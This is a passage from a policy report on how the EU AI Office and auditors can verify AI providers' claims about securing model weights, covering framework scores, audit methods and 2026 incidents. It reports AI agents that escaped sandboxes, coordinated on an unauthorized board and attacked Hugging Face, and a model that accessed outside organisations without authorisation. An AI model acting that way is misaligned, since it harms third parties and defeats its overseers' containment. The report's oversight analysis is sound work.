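- its Security Goal, covering outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects
- the specific measures it uses now and plans to use, for every risk and every risk tier
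- how those measures achieve 23 objectives, which condense the 25 entries on the Code's list
- the limitations of its measures, which it must consider when deciding how much safety margin it needs

The second item is the most demanding because a company with four risks and three tiers for each would have to explain its security 12 times, though many of the answers could be the same. METR suggests drawing the details from standards published by RAND, NIST and others.

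The fourth item would fill a gap in the Code, which doesn't require a Model Report to describe the limitations of security measures.

OpenAI's public summary would cover many of the 23 objectives, at least in outline, but not the Security Goal or the tiers. Anthropic's documents would cover more of the goal, with the exception for sophisticated insiders.

The template has become less strict, as the Code did during drafting. An earlier version by METR committed the company to at least RAND's SL3. The August 2025 version lets the company set its own goal and mentions SL3 and SL4 as examples of good practice. METR also warns that its sample measures may not be enough for the tiers they accompany, so a company that copied them without checking could have a complete document but inadequate security.

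### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, published the December 2025 study. It checked each of the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores. For each score, it recorded the relevant quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can see where it lost points.

The study uses "containment" to mean measures that protect weights from both theft by people and a model copying itself out. Ideally, a framework specifies the measurable level of security that must already be in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. The researchers also wanted companies to explain why that level would keep the remaining risk acceptable, and to stop development if they could not reach it.

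Risk treatment, one of the study's four dimensions, includes containment, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is safe. The last column of the table gives the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in the industry for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
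| Treating risks, including containment | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The combined score of 54% is the most useful figure for a regulator because it means a typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors have already made. The company could hardly object that those promises are impossible.

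The main reason to read the low scores with caution is that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores whether a commitment is on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company with excellent security and a short framework would therefore score badly. The researchers also measured the frameworks against those in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and other experts might have chosen different criteria.

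Both leading companies have since published new documents, which would probably raise some scores and lower others. Anthropic has added dated goals, a duty to disclose redactions and outside reviews of some reports, which should help its governance score. But its policy now recommends SL4, whereas the study's criteria call for a required level of defence. OpenAI's new framework lists more measures in one place and commits the company to a public changelog, but it still contains no measurable level of security. On containment, the study's main criticism, that commitments are vague, still applies to both companies.

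### Whether detail helps attackers

Companies defend short security sections by saying that details help thieves. Anthropic gives "not giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors" as one reason for redacting its public goals. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* covers weight security in about two pages, directly after an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the section on weight security is in the appendix on monitoring and takes up less than one page.

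Some secrecy is sensible. A thief who knew the cap on outgoing data could stay just below it, and one who knew which servers were waiting for an update would attack those first. Anthropic applies the same reasoning inside the company. In July 2026 it stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all ordinary staff, because some of the contents are too sensitive to share so widely. It now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will get the unredacted versions.

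The argument for secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything. Anthropic itself published a list of 17 planned groups of measures in 2024, some of them quite detailed. Engineers would get only temporary access to weights, after a colleague approved the request and they confirmed it on a physical device. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait and to sweep its offices for listening devices. Announcing the bait may even help, since a thief who finds a file of weights can't be sure it is real. A company that can publish this much can surely name the attackers it defends against and state how often it reviews access.

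If publishing a detail would be dangerous, a provider can still share it in confidence with a regulator, or with an independent expert who publishes a conclusion. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers almost all of its Risk Report and asks them to comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether its redactions are reasonable. The public can't check the redacted passages but can learn whether a qualified outsider objected to the redactions.

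Anthropic's review policy has two weaknesses. First, it guarantees a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions hide something important, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Second, the reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from judging whether a data centre could stop a spy. Anthropic may split a report among several reviewers by subject, so it could give the security pages to a security specialist, but the policy doesn't require it to.

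OpenAI's auditors know security, but OpenAI's public framework doesn't specify which systems they examined, so a customer or journalist can't tell whether the ISO certificate covers the machines OpenAI uses to train its models. OpenAI could publish the scope without telling an attacker anything useful.

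## How regulators and auditors check the documents

The AI Office receives much more detail than the public does, but those details can still be wrong. The Office can't enter a data centre to compare a Model Report with the machines it describes, so it has to rely on other checks or on auditors with better access.

### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
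| Reading the documents | Missing measures, contradictions, changes since the last version | A consistent account of something nobody does |
| Asking written questions | Figures and dates that the documents omit | Whatever a narrow answer avoids |
| Interviewing staff | Shortcuts and exceptions that nobody wrote down | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Sampling records | How often people break a rule | Rare failures, and events that left no record |
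| Attempting intrusion | Whether the defences stop a real attempt | Weaknesses that the testers had no time or permission to look for |

Regulators and auditors can find some problems just by reading the documents, without access to the company. For example, if Larkfield's published California framework promises access reviews every three months and its Model Report promises them every six, at least one of the documents is out of date.

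Written questions work best when the provider has to look up the answer. "When did you last review access to the weights, and how many accounts did you remove?" is better than "Do you review access regularly?", because a provider can say yes to the second without checking its records. A false answer to the more specific question can lead to a fine.

Interviewers should talk to the people who do the work as well as those who write the policies. They might ask a Larkfield engineer to show how she moves weights to a new server when a customer is waiting. If she uses a shared folder that the policy forbids, they have learned something that no policy document would contain. She may not show them this if her manager is in the room. The AI Office can't order interviews about the security of a model, but a provider's staff can approach it themselves. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the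 AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

Sampling works well for estimating how often staff follow a procedure. Suppose 2% of the requests to copy Larkfield's weights lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 60 random requests has a 70% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), and she would need to check 149 for a 95% chance. If she finds no failures among the 60, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

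A successful intrusion proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because testers may put in far less effort than real attackers. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. Under the Code's minimum, defences are meant to withstand an outside group of ten professionals working for perhaps six months, or about 260 person-weeks. The test would therefore involve about 2% of that effort, although AI agents could help testers narrow the gap.

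To check the security of model weights, the AI Office can read documents, ask questions and demand records. It could also sample remotely by obtaining a full list of accounts, choosing 60 and asking for proof of each account's last review. It depends on providers and their auditors for interviews and intrusion tests. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), but testing a model's capabilities doesn't show whether someone could steal it.

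### A true statement about a register

Suppose Larkfield writes this in its Model Report:

> Larkfield keeps a register of the devices and locations that store the model's weights. On 1 June 2027, its security team checked all 412 entries and found every copy in its listed location.

Both sentences are true, but Larkfield has four other copies:

- an engineer compressed the model for an experiment, and the register covers only full-size versions
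- a backup system copied the engineer's server overnight, including the compressed weights
- a failed drive went back to its manufacturer with the weights still on it
- an outside tester received one registered copy and made another for a colleague

The security team checked only the copies already in the register and did not search the company's storage for others.

A careful reader would notice that the statement doesn't mention a search for unregistered copies. The AI Office could then ask how many the last search found and what Larkfield counts as a copy. Larkfield would have to give a number or admit that it had not searched.

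An auditor could learn more. The engineer would probably mention her compressed version if asked about her experiments, since she has no reason to hide it. The auditor might also find that version and its backup by picking storage devices from Larkfield's purchase records and searching them for large files. The search wouldn't reveal the other two copies because they are no longer on Larkfield's premises. To find those, the auditor would need to check the drive's shipping records and talk to the outside tester.

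She could also test the search itself by placing a harmless file, about the same size as the weights, on a research server. If Larkfield's next search misses the file, it would probably miss a real copy too.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. "Simple" probably refers to the initial request.

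More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Not all of them had to describe how they protect their model weights. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while the security questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

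Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, described the security questions to Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know:

- how providers stop people or AI from stealing a model, including through cybersecurity and physical protection
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with security recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

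In October, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

These topics match the Code fairly well, though the question about outsiders' recommendations goes beyond it. The Code requires providers to give outsiders a secure way to report problems, but a company could meet that requirement without acting on any reports. A provider with dated records of what it fixed could answer the question easily.

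Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, which fits Mätzler's date for the requests. Some reports give a later date. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates them to 29 August, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) covered them as news on 1 September.

### The questions about specific incidents

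Reports also differ on whether the Commission asked about the summer's break-ins in August or separately. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, as Constantin describes, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside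 organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

At least some of the questions about "loss-of-control incidents" came later than the August request and separately from it. The best evidence is the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which says that the panel of independent experts advising the AI Office has contributed questions to the incident requests since a special meeting on 9 October. It is still unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had also received the general security questions in August.

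The Commission asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Asking for every instance is a good way to test a company's records, because a company with poor logs can't be sure its answer is complete. If another breach comes to light later, the Commission can check whether it was on the list.

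OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the questions about the incidents. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. They thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The replies are confidential, and little is publicly known about how the companies answered the August questions.

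Checking the providers' replies requires staff as well as legal powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If ten providers each described 25 measures, those 40 people would have 250 descriptions to assess alongside their work on biological weapons and other risks. A report by the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The scientific panel helps because some of its 60 experts have experience of technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

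### What readers could have foreseen in 2026

Incidents offer a rare chance to compare documents with events. They are a biased sample, because a defence that works seldom makes the news.

The relevant measure in the Hugging Face case was the sandbox. OpenAI's public framework, released about two months before the break-in, lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. METR investigated the incident in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

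A reader of OpenAI's framework could not have predicted this, because the same words could describe a secure sandbox or a leaky one. At most, the reader could have noticed that the description was too general to test. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's staff had observed unusual communication during testing in May but let training continue. An interviewer who had asked the team in June whether the agents had done anything odd might have heard about it before the attack.

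Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

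The relevant measures were those against unauthorised network access, such as strong logins and zero trust. A reader might have suspected this kind of weakness, though not the particular software, because the Code has no general entry on suppliers. Anthropic's statement that its weights were untouched is consistent with a design that keeps them apart from ordinary business systems. The statement doesn't prove the design works, because the researchers may not have tried to reach the weights. Salary records and messages could help a later attacker work out which employees have access to the weights and which of them are unhappy.

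The third case is still before a court. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

The Code's relevant measures are background checks, training to recognise insider threats, and inspections of sensitive workplaces for unauthorised devices. A dated list of the rooms a company inspects could have shown whether it treated a conference room as sensitive, though no document could have predicted what one employee would do. A security programme built around weights can easily overlook such rooms. If a routine inspection found the device, the measure worked, but a chance discovery would suggest a gap.

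### Outside audits and evaluators inside companies

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, including Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Its examples are the computing power a company uses and the results of its model evaluations, but the argument applies equally to a register of weights.

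An outside audit is the most direct way to check what a provider's documents say about model weights, because an auditor with access can search the devices as well as read the register. Illinois will require yearly audits, but the auditors will check whether a developer follows the developer's own framework. A more useful audit for the EU would examine whether the attackers named in the Security Goal could break in. This would cost more and require specialists, who are scarce.

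An audit is also temporary, and a company can tidy up before it begins. Evaluators who work inside a company can see what happens when a deadline approaches and someone asks for an exception. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. A few days earlier, Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but together they show that voluntary access is weak because the company decides who gets it and when.

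Evaluators who work inside a company also create risks. A foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them, so the company would have to vet them like its own engineers. After two years of working alongside the staff, they may be reluctant to write a harsh report. Rotating evaluators regularly would help with this, but each new evaluator would have to learn the systems and would add to the number of people who know them.

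For weight security, a yearly audit with surprise visits would probably provide most of the benefit of resident evaluators, with fewer permanent insiders. The case for resident evaluators is stronger for sandboxes, because the warning signs in the Hugging Face case appeared during ordinary work, months before an annual audit might have found them.

### Common formats

A regulator can't easily compare companies that each choose what to report. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor called Brackwell both write, "We control access to weights and keep a register of copies." A common form could reveal large differences:

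| Entry | Larkfield | Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights | 18 | 240 |
| Last access review | March 2027 | November 2025 |
| Unregistered copies found in the last search | 2 | No search |
| Servers without confidential computing | 40 of 2,000 | Not counted |

The form must distinguish "none found" from "no search". Otherwise, Brackwell would look safer than Larkfield because Brackwell never searched. The form must also define terms such as "copy". One company might count a large model spread across 64 machines as one copy, while another might count it as 64.

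Martino Lena makes a related but less prescriptive proposal. She wants the next version of the Code to include a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points at which developers make judgements that science can't settle. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why. Her examples come from safety testing. When OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, for instance, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. This makes OpenAI less likely to underestimate the model's capabilities and more likely to overestimate them.

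Security involves similar judgements, such as whether a compressed model counts as a copy, or how many months of attack a test should represent. Under Martino Lena's proposal, the AI Office could see which companies make unusual choices without knowing which choice is right. But a company could disclose a poor choice every year without improving it, and the list would cover only the choices the regulator had thought of.

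Companies could also manipulate the numbers on a form. Brackwell could lower its reported number of people with access from 240 to 20 by having all 240 share 20 accounts, which would make its security worse. So the AI Office would still need someone to sample the records behind the numbers. Even so, a common form is the cheapest of these proposals, and a regulator with few security experts would benefit from it most.

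### Independence and access

Auditors get their money, their access and often their future work from the companies they examine. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Providers could instead pay into a fund that the regulator uses to pay auditors it appoints for fixed terms. Auditors would then have less incentive to please the provider, but the regulator would need to know which audit firms are competent.

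The field is also small. Ziosi and her colleagues disclose that the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing California's law, include one who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has since joined OpenAI, and a writer who now works at the state office that receives incident reports. This doesn't show that anyone was biased, and banning such moves would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. It would be more practical to require disclosure and a waiting period before an auditor joins a company she has examined.

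An independent auditor with poor access can mislead readers. If Larkfield shows her only its policies, she knows little more than the AI Office does, but her signature may make the same claims look verified. Her report should list the systems she examined, the people she interviewed without a manager present, and every request that Larkfield refused. Publishing the number of refusals would help readers judge how much weight to give her conclusion and would reveal little of use to attackers.

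### The regulator's own archive

Every stronger check gives the AI Office more information that a spy could steal by breaking in, such as which measures providers have postponed and what their testers found. In July 2026, Eunews (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that "the Commission is a target for cyberattacks".

The scientific panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. These declarations discourage experts from talking, but they don't protect documents on a stolen laptop.

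The simplest way for the AI Office to protect sensitive security details is to collect fewer of them. It rarely needs the address of every server that holds weights. It could ask for the number of copies, the result of the last search and an auditor's confirmation, and have its staff read the full register at the provider's premises. But if the provider keeps the only copy of the register, it could change the document before the Office returns. The Office can detect such a change by keeping a cryptographic hash of the version it read, which would be useless to a thief.

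The Office will still have to store some sensitive documents, since the Code requires providers to send it their full Model Reports. It could keep each provider's documents separate, limit who can open them, and delete testers' detailed findings once the provider has fixed the problems. However, the Office may need those findings as evidence if it later imposes a fine.

The AI Office could also apply the Code's method to its own archive by naming the attackers the archive must withstand and having outsiders test it. Those attackers would have to include states, because the archive may describe the defences of companies that states already want to steal from. A provider asked to hand over its most sensitive documents could reasonably want to see the test results.
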